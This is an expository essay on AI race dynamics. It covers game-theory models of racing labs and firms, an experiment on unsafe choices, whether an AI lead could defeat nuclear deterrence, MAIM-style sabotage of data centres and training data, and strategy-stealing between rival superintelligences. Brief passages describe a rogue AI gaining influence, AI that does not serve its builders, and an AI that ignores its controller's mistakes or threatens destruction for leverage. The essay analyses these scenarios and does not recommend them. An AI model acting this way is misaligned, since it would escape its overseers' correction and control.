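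The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each laboratory first has to bear the full hazard it creates, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the full-speed race, the two figures are 69 and 20 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, which leaves no unique way to divide the extra risk between them.

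In the model, one laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the common rule's pace, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, findings are published with delays, and foreign rivals can read them too.

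### Firms that keep earning

A race can also be dangerous without a prize at the end. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. Each firm earns profits throughout, and these rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur at a hazard rate λ, which depends on the more advanced firm's progress. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they go on earning.

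The rule for when to stop comes from a thought experiment. Both firms have reached stage t, and one of them imagines that the other will stop there. If it stops too, its future profits have some present value V. If it carries on for a short time dt, its profits grow at a proportional rate G, which adds G·V·dt to that value. But it also runs a risk λ(t)·dt of losing V altogether. Carrying on pays if G·V is greater than λ(t)·V, so the firm should stop as soon as

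G ≤ λ(t)

V appears on both sides and cancels, so neither the size of the market nor the firm's patience affects the answer.

A firm that reasons like this is too optimistic, because its rival has not stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that rational firms that can see each other never go further than this optimistic firm would. They also prove that such firms go at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started.

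Suppose that the two firms divide a fixed market and the first firm's share is

e^(t1) / (e^(t1) + e^(t2))

where t1 and t2 are the stages they have reached, and let the hazard be 0.1t. Differentiating the logarithm of the share gives 1 minus the share. G therefore equals the rival's share of the market, which makes sense because that is all there is left to take. When the firms are level, G is one half. The upper limit is where 0.1t = 0.5, so t = 5. If the rival is stuck at zero, G is 1/(e^t + 1), which equals 0.1t when t is about 1.6.

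The leading firm therefore stops at a stage between 1.6 and 5. The chance of a disaster on the way to stage t is 1 − e^(−0.05t²), which is about 12 percent at stage 1.6 and 71 percent at stage 5. Because the two firms' shares always add up to 1, they gain nothing jointly by taking this risk, and a single owner of both would stop at stage zero.

Neither firm can get that result by stopping at zero on its own, because its rival would carry on to 1.6 and take 84 percent of the market. If one firm stops at 3, the other carries on to about 3.6 and takes 64 percent. If both firms survive to 5, they can stop there safely, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue.

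The last step requires each firm to see quickly that the other has stopped. If this takes too long, a firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also add a chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. If firms think this is too likely, even two rational firms race until disaster strikes.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for both firms to stop. If both plan to stop on the same day and news travels quickly, each loses little by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped, but if both do this, neither stops. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three units of time on average, two rational firms can still stop together. If it takes one unit, they always race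 to ruin, and if it takes half a unit, they can stop again.

### Racing and pacing

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop both assumptions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm is no further along than safety research. While it is ahead, both firms face a hazard, even if they pause.

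Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the firm in front may wait for it. Once the two are level with each other and with safety research, both advance at speed g. Firms that start too far ahead of safety research may race anyway, because they would give up too much by waiting.

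A firm's profit grows at rate α as it advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival advances. Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a constant hazard. If both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, so pacing together is better for both if the hazard is at least 0.5. A firm in front of a rival that races regardless gives up more by slowing down, (1 − g)α, or 1. This creates three regions:

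- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting cooperation is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up racing or pacing. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens no longer is.

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it would disappear if a rival's progress did not harm a firm's profits. Faster safety research also makes cooperation easier. If g rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm that waits for safety research then gives up less growth. A greater danger has the same effect, provided the firms recognise it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard exactly, which no AI laboratory does.

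Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a rival can see a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a delay L. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead once the rival starts racing too. In the example above, with a hazard of 0.75, pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than about 0.27 units of time. A delay of that length allows a secret lead of about 0.13, or roughly an eighth of what a firm can develop in one unit of time at full speed. Pacing is impossible at any delay if the hazard is below 0.5, and possible at every delay if it is above 1.

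Laboratories could therefore gain from letting outsiders see their unreleased models, because each would know that a rival could not pull ahead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR do this from inside the companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information raises the danger. Their teams choose only once, so a team can use what it learns only to cut its own precautions, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond if a rival stops cooperating.

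### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race online. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if not. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if not. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

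Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the player who made them. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The prize creates a strong incentive to cut corners a little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. Even at the highest maximum risk, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so the average payoff is about 99.

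The experimenters recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the task. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction, and the difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups was close to zero.

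Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later. It differed significantly from both other groups, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Unsafe choices were more common at the higher risks according to a figure caption, but less common according to the discussion and the signs of the test results.

The finding in the paper's title came from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

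The effect of position also depended on the player's own last move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were instead estimated to play Unsafe more often when they were ahead. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because Unsafe moves also put people ahead. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. It also can't show how people would have played without a prize, because every group competed for the same one.

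### Taking the prize away

Removing the reward for coming first from each model shows which conclusions depend on it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, that reward is the enmity e. If e is zero, the follower has no reason to overtake, so the leader can choose complete safety even in a dead heat. The claim that a close race is the most dangerous therefore depends on the prize. The laggard's decision to quit in races where rivals take turns, like Harris and Vickers's, also depends on the prize, because there is nothing else to race for. In the experiment, the single Unsafe move that gained 40 points would gain less than half a point without the prize, even under the same setback rule.

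In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent if speed no longer affects who wins. This is higher than the 6 percent under the common rule because each laboratory still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no final prize, but firms may still race until disaster strikes if each profits from being further ahead and cannot count on its rival to stop. Convincing governments and companies that AI has no finish line might therefore make them race less desperately, but it would not by itself make them stop. Because competitors choose their speed before anyone has reached the finish line, two governments that wrongly believed in a decisive prize would take the same risks as if it were real.

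## Whether a lead in AI can subdue an armed rival

For a government, a decisive win would mean gaining power over its enemies. Better AI can lead to that power only through several stages, and the rival can respond at each one. The AI has to make discoveries, engineers have to turn them into weapons, and factories have to build those weapons in useful numbers. Armed forces then have to defeat or paralyse the rival's forces, and the winner has to keep control afterwards.

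### From a discovery to a weapon in the field

Suppose the leading country takes four months to discover and design a new weapon and twelve more to build and deploy it. It has the weapon in month 16. A rival that is a year behind and works at the same pace has it in month 28, so the leader is the only one with the weapon for a year. Slow factories don't shorten the lead here, but they give the rival more time to react. If the rival's spies get the design in month 6, it can start building at once and have the weapon in month 18, only two months after the leader. The rival could also use the time to hide its forces or to attack first.

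In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner relies on the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a lead in AI could be decisive in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

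Like Kokotajlo, he equates a short lead with decades of progress at the old pace. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years of earlier progress, about the gap in the Gulf War. He adds that a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because superhuman hacking could shut down the rival's forces.

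The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can destroy an army. It is much weaker evidence of how fast a country can acquire such weapons, because the coalition already had them, along with trained crews. Even so, the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces and over five weeks bombing before the ground war began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years because the coalition chose not to march on Baghdad.

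In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon stresses that ideas take time to put into use. Even if an AI had a brilliant plan for a drone swarm, people would still have to make thousands of decisions about factories, production and training, and many of them would want different things. For example, the United States chose the design for the F-35 fighter in 2001 but didn't declare the first squadron ready for combat until 2015.

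Electricity is a closer parallel to AI, and Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied its effect on war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, change military strength broadly but late. Much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy. Practical generators were on sale in the 1870s, but radar did not become important in war until about 1940. Cheap electricity also let manufacturers produce aluminium in bulk, which they used to build most of the aircraft of the Second World War. In Ding and Dafoe's account, the advantage goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology, so the country with the best laboratory might not benefit most.

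Unlike electricity, AI might work out its own uses, design the new weapons, plan the factories and train the crews in simulators. This could shorten the process from decades to years. To shorten it to weeks, AI would also have to speed up mining, construction and testing.

Cyberattacks need no new factories, so an AI that found a flaw in an enemy's network could exploit it the same day. Fearon grants that if only one side had an AI able to root out every intrusion and disable the enemy's command and surveillance systems, its conventional forces could gain a great deal in the short run. If both sides had one, neither could be sure that its own equipment would work, and both might be more reluctant to start a war. Because victims repair their systems, an attacker would also need forces ready to take advantage of the confusion before it passed.

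### How fast factories could multiply

Forecasters who expect the industrial stage to be short assume that robots will build more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. In a later part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allows for further changes, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and his central estimate becomes one doubling every four to eight months. Both estimates are of the fastest possible growth, which today's American economy could not reach straight away because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder notes in the first part of the series that most economists expect AI-driven growth of a few percentage points at best.

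Even at Binder's speeds, a short lead does not produce an overwhelming industrial advantage. If output doubles every year, a three-month head start makes a country's economy 19 percent larger than an otherwise equal rival's. A three-year head start makes it eight times as large. China's factories now produce at least one and a half times as much as America's, so at this pace the United States would need a head start of about seven months to match China's output. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

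Davidson explores a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether a country could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. If every economy grows at the same steady rate, their shares never change. But once machines do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so larger economies may grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the explosive case of the growth law, k = 2, applied to output instead of capability:

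Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − c·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, and c sets the pace.

Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and is initially growing at 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 percent and is initially growing at 20 percent, and both growth rates rise as output grows. After three years the leader's output has risen tenfold, and its share is 86 percent. Its share reaches 99 percent less than four months later, when it is producing about 200 times as much as at the start. In those last months its output doubles roughly every four weeks. Davidson thinks that advanced technology might eventually allow physical infrastructure to double in weeks, but no industrial economy has come close to that.

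In this model, a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. If it has less, the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

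Davidson worries most about the objection that technology spreads. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. A superintelligent American system might tell German workers how to build robots in Germany, and those robots would build more robots. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for America and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports.

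In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argued that a project run by AIs would hardly leak, as Bostrom also suggested. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could therefore outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That is a big condition, because a country that saw itself shrinking toward 1 percent of the world economy would have strong reason to consider military intervention, which Davidson deliberately leaves out of his analysis.

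A huge economy doesn't by itself let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, but as Fearon notes, its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Economic growth on Davidson's scale would give the leader military control over such a country only if the leader could buy a way past those weapons.

### Getting past nuclear weapons

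A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani calls it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence, because striking first is suicidal if the victim can retaliate with unacceptable damage. Deterrence therefore depends less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive a first strike.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the stakes. A country with much better drones might therefore take a disputed border region from a nuclear-armed rival, but it could not safely send its army into the rival's capital. *Superintelligence Strategy*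 (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the rival's deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overcomes it.

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy almost every weapon at nearly the same time. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all of them only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it needs about a 99.99 percent chance against each target. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a flaw shared by all the rival's launchers could make the attack much easier, and a fault in the attacker's own system could make the whole attack fail.

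The first proposed way to subdue a nuclear-armed rival is to find its weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to reveal the quietest submarines and land-based mobile missile launchers. He also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones slipping across the border to sabotage nuclear forces. Fearon answers that the defender can add decoys, hide weapons in advance or move submarines into lakes such as Baikal and Superior, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be too hard for any computer.

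The Gulf War supports Fearon. The coalition controlled the sky, but Iraq kept firing Scud missiles from mobile launchers until the end of the war. The US Air Force's survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher, and some of the pilots' targets may have been decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors have improved a lot since 1991, so this shows only that a country with a large enough technological lead to destroy an army may still be unable to find its missiles.

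The side that leads in AI could also try to shoot down its rival's missiles. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles, but more than half of those weapons were actually slow drones. Stopping 99 percent of 300 missiles would also still let three through, and three nuclear warheads can destroy three cities. Fearon adds that the rival could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as using missiles that change course in flight or smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop.

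The last approach is to disable the systems leaders use to order a launch. Fearon would protect these by disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks and by using random codes printed on paper. He also thinks such an attack would only work temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. Some countries already prepare for a loss of contact. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain if Britain has been destroyed. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. These arrangements make retaliation more certain, but they also raise the risk of a launch that no living leader has ordered.

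Other writers expect deterrence to fail if the gap in AI is large. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could let a country disarm its rivals without provoking devastating retaliation. In an earlier post, Pimpale says a country that could do this to every other nuclear power would have a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* responds more directly to Fearon's point about countermeasures, arguing that they give a country time to build better ones, but that a country without comparable AI will not build them fast enough.

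The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. A rival three months behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's and thousands of weapons that it can move or disguise immediately, but a rival whose AI is several generations behind may not even know what to guard against. Fearon himself says that time to adapt would help the defender. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison between a person wondering how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power and a gorilla wondering how people might defeat it.

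Fearon's best argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real opponent. He therefore doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. But the attacker could practise parts of it. American submarines followed Soviet ones during the Cold War, and a country that could track every enemy submarine for a year would have good evidence that it could find them. It would have much less evidence that thousands of other steps would all work on the same morning. A cautious government would probably not take the risk, but an unusually reckless or desperate one might.

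### The American monopoly of 1945–1949

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that people who write about superintelligence often look for lessons in the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The American lead did not prevent any of this or stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

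One reason is that America had too few bombs. It had about nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Nor would it stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe, which gave Stalin a way to retaliate without nuclear weapons.

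Another explanation is that American leaders did not want to use the bomb this way. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Some prominent people did want to exploit the monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, although some scholars think he wanted only to threaten war.

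American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for one. The Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, thanks partly to spies.

A shortage of bombs cannot fully explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 200 and few reliable means of delivering them to American cities. Fear for western Europe and unwillingness to start another world war must have mattered a lot. The earlier nuclear monopoly may still have helped the United States by discouraging Stalin from invading western Europe.

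Retaliation, the main obstacle in Truman's time, would be a greater one today, because China and Russia can strike American cities as well as America's allies. But an AI that speeds up research could make its owner's lead more valuable each month, whereas the atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next bomb. A software weapon would also not be scarce, since making another copy costs almost nothing. Restraint is the hardest part to carry over to AI, because Truman's reluctance to kill millions of people is weak evidence of what another government would do, especially if it believed it could disarm its rival with hardly any deaths.

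### Attacking before the finish

Governments might start a war because they believed a lead in AI could subdue a nuclear power, even if no lead could. Karl Mueller of RAND argues, in the same volume as Fearon, that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. He examines the danger of preventive attack, in which a country strikes to stop a rival's progress before the rival becomes too strong.

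The logic fits in one line. Let p be the chance, in the eyes of the country that is behind, that the rival's project will lead to domination, and let D be how bad that would be. Let q be the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attack looks worthwhile if

p·q·D > C

When D is 100, p is 20 percent and q is 50 percent, a government would attack if it expected the cost to be below 10. If it thought there was no finish line, p would be close to zero, and it would not have this reason to attack.

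Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this temptation could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive who told Trump in an advertisement that America must win "the AI War". They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country considering using AI to gain control of the world should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and so should not try.

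"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks. A rival would start by spying, then move on to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

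A country could bury its data centres to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that mutual vulnerability already exists and that governments should preserve it. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack and to allow inspections.

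The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being attacked. Those powers let each other keep their weapons and threaten to respond if they are used, but under MAIM a country has to act while its rival is still training its AI. It must therefore judge when ordinary research has turned into a bid for domination, which is hard if an intelligence explosion has no sharp beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that AI inspectors could one day check a rival's data centres without revealing its secrets.

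In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage would work well enough. An attack may only delay a rival's project. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and an attack sets it back five. The attacker is now two months ahead, and its own project becomes the obvious next target. If one side is much better at sabotage, it wins the race. If each side can keep hitting the other, neither finishes, which is the stalemate that Hendrycks and colleagues want. Hendrycks and colleagues intend it to last only long enough for governments to agree on inspections and develop AI more safely, not for decades.

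The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They concede that either might risk it if the rival were visibly in an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, then let China test a bomb in 1964. Secret sabotage is easier to believe because the attacker risks less, but an attack small enough to hide may do too little damage to matter.

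Mueller groups the possible defences against preventive attack into three strategies, each changing a different part of the formula. Stronger protection lowers q, the chance that an attack succeeds. Threats of retaliation raise C. Reassurance lowers p or D, by persuading the rival that the project will not lead to domination or that life under the leader would be bearable. These strategies can conflict. Fortifying a data centre makes it harder to destroy, but a rival may take this as a sign that its owner is preparing to dominate, while leaving it exposed to reassure the rival makes it easier to attack.

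Threatening to respond in kind may not deter the country that is behind. If both sides lost their best AI projects, the leader would have lost more, so the follower might welcome the exchange. Mueller compares this trade to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen in chess. The leader would have to threaten something besides the follower's AI, which brings back the danger of a wider war. A crisis over another issue, such as Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also be more dangerous if either side feared its nuclear deterrent was about to stop working.

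China's leaders might not want to attack American AI projects. Mueller suggests that they may prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs first and then put the technology to better use. In that case they would rather spy on the leading American project than sabotage it, since wrecking it would destroy the technology they hoped to copy.

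## Two superintelligences at the same time

If neither side attacks, and spying and copying keep the follower close, the United States and China could acquire superintelligences within months of each other. If neither could disarm the other, the race would have no winner. The rivalry would continue and could lead to a lasting balance, a war or an agreement.

### Copying the rival's strategy

One argument for a lasting balance comes from the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The mathematician John Nash showed in the 1940s that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as though moving second, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible.

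Christiano applied this idea to AI in 2019. His strategy-stealing assumption is that a group of people can copy any strategy an AI with similar resources uses to gain influence over the distant future, and do so about as successfully. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1 percent. People could form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and copy its strategy. Each group could expect to do as well as the AI, so people would keep 99 percent on average.

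Two equal powers can copy each other, so neither can expect to end up with more than half. If China's system turns most of the country's steel into robots that make more robots, America's system can do the same.

When the powers are unequal, copying the rival's strategy protects the stronger side better than the weaker one. If the split is 75 to 25, the stronger side can divide its resources into three blocks the size of its rival's, copy the rival with each, and expect to keep three quarters. If the split is 60 to 40, it can match its rival with 40 and leave the other 20 idle, which guarantees it only half. The weaker side has no guarantee, because some strategies, such as blockading every enemy port, may work with 60 percent of the world's resources and fail with 40. The weaker side keeps its share only if each ship, chip or factory is as useful to a small power as to a large one.

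Christiano thinks the assumption is strictly false but close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. He worries most that it could fail because people may not be able to make AI serve them. In that case, copying a rival's strategy of building a very capable AI would help the AI rather than the people who built it.

The assumption also fails if attacking is easier than defending. No move in Hex removes the other player from the game, but if the first large cyberattack can permanently shut down a rival's data centres, the rival never gets a chance to copy the attack. Secrecy causes a similar problem, since a country can't copy a plan it learns about only when the plan succeeds.

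Advantages of scale would break the balance more slowly. In Davidson's model of explosive growth, a country with 60 percent of world output outgrows everyone else even if they all copy its methods perfectly.

A country can also fall behind by spending money on things other than growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One reinvests nearly everything and grows by 30 percent a year, while the other spends more on its citizens' comfort and grows by 20 percent. After ten years the first has 69 percent of their combined output, and after twenty it has 83 percent. The second could copy the first at any time, but only by giving up some of the comfort it wanted the wealth for.

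Scruples have the same effect when only one side has them. A government that cares whether its people live can be threatened with an engineered plague, but it can't make the same threat against an AI with no people to protect. In an extreme case, a party with 1 percent of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. Whoever holds the other 99 percent could not copy this strategy, because they would have far more to lose.

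Obedience may also handicap an AI. One critic of Christiano's argument points out that people make many mistakes, and an AI that defers to its controller's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. If the American system had to wait for a Senate vote before every important move and the Chinese system did not, the American system would be at a disadvantage even if the two were equally intelligent.

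### Why rivals fight when both would lose

A balance of power doesn't guarantee peace, since countries of roughly equal strength have often fought each other. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on the result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why even rational governments sometimes fail to do this.

Suppose America and China both claim deep-seabed minerals worth 100 in total. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and the war costs each side 20. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 30, so they could agree on anything from 31–69 to 69–31. Such a deal is possible because war is costly, and higher costs widen the range of splits both would accept. If war cost each side 40, fighting would be worth only 10 to each,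 and even an 89–11 split would be better for both.

Private information can remove that room for a deal. If each government thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 80 − 20 = 60 from war and won't accept less. Together they want 120, but there is only 100 to share. They could solve this by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

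Fearon's other main cause of war is that governments can't bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose whoever strikes first wins 80 percent of the time. A first strike is then worth 60 to either side, which is more than an even split. Only one side can strike first, so both would still do better on average with an even split than with war, but each would have a reason to break the agreement by attacking. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

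The same problem arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the seabed yields its 100 over ten years, at 10 a year, and China knows that America will be able to dictate terms from the second year on. America can give China all of the first year's 10, but China can't count on anything after that. War now is worth 30 to China, so it fights. America would be willing to promise China 4 a year, which would give China 40 and America 60, but once America was strong enough it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

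Finally, the two sides may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because rivals can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. In the seabed example, if the two countries toss a coin for all the minerals, each can expect 50, which is better than war. But the loser gets nothing from the toss and can still get 30 by fighting, so the toss settles the matter only if something forces the loser to accept the result.

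This matters for superintelligence because world supremacy looks like the most indivisible prize of all. If Powell is right, two powers could still share its benefits, provided they could make the arrangement binding.

### What superintelligent advisers would change

Better advisers should help most when two governments honestly disagree about who would win a war. Governments can reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is too complicated for people to calculate. Leaders also learn less from their rivals than they should. A superintelligent adviser could routinely treat an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that its own side's chances in battle were worse than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done this.

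Secrets are harder to deal with. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan knew that its army was much better than the Russians believed. Announcing this would not have convinced them, and revealing its plan would have helped them counter it. The problem is even worse for a weapon that exploits a flaw in the enemy's software, because the enemy can repair the flaw as soon as it has seen proof. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that satellites can show how many data centres a country has but not what runs inside them, although spies in the leading projects would help.

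Two rival countries with superintelligences might be able to compare their strength without revealing their secrets to each other, which people could never do. They could jointly build a third AI that examined both sides' secrets in a sealed building, reported only each side's chance of winning and was then erased. They would have to trust that neither had tampered with it. They would also have to want to know the answer, even though it could give a country that was falling behind a new reason to attack.

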